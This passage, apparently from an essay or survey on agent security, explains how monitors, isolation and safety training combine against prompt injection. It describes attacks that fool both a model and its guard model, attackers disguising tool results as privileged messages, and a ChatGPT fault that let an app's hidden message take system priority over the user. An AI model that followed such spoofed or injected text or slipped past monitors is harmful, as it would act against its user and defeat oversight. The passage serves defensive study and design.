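If the monitor missed 1 percent of forbidden calls regardless of the attack, it would lower a model failure rate of 0.05 percent to 5 in a million. But if the attacks that fool the model are also the ones the monitor misses, adding the monitor would barely lower the rate.

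A monitor made of ordinary software has a good chance of failing independently of the model, because persuasive text has no effect on a check of the recipient's address. A second language model is a weaker safeguard. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both a model and its guard by combining an attack on each. Nasr and colleagues also beat every detector they tested, along with the model it protected.

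Training can also depend on the software around the model. The instruction hierarchy works only if that software labels each message with its true source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged label, so attackers try to make a tool result look privileged. If they succeed, the training gives their text more influence.

Wang and colleagues found a single software fault in ChatGPT that defeated both the separation between apps and the model's trained ranking of message sources. The interface for outside apps accepted an undocumented setting that gave an app's message the same priority as a system message, and another that hid the message from the user. A model trained to put system messages first would then have followed the app over the user.

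The best way to test either isolation or safety training is to assume that the other has failed. Zhou and colleagues tested isolation this way by forcing ELBA's agents to obey the attacker, and Fokou did so by sending harmful calls straight to Parallax's validator. Safety training can be tested by running the model with the monitor switched off.

### Combining them

Developers increasingly describe isolation and safety training as parts of one system. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human testing, layered safeguards and live monitoring. Claude Code has a model assess each action, and also uses permission rules and an optional operating-system sandbox. Even Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

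*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports such combinations as long as the model's judgement is never the only authorisation for a protected action. A strict policy blocks many harmless calls, so Zhou and colleagues, like Kolluri and colleagues, suggest using the policy to decide which calls need a person's approval.

In Alice's assistant, strict training would make the quarantined model less likely to report a false weekday. Alice would review only requests outside her policy, such as one to add a colleague to the meeting. An attacker who got past the training would still need a fault in the monitor, or Alice's approval, to get the reset code.
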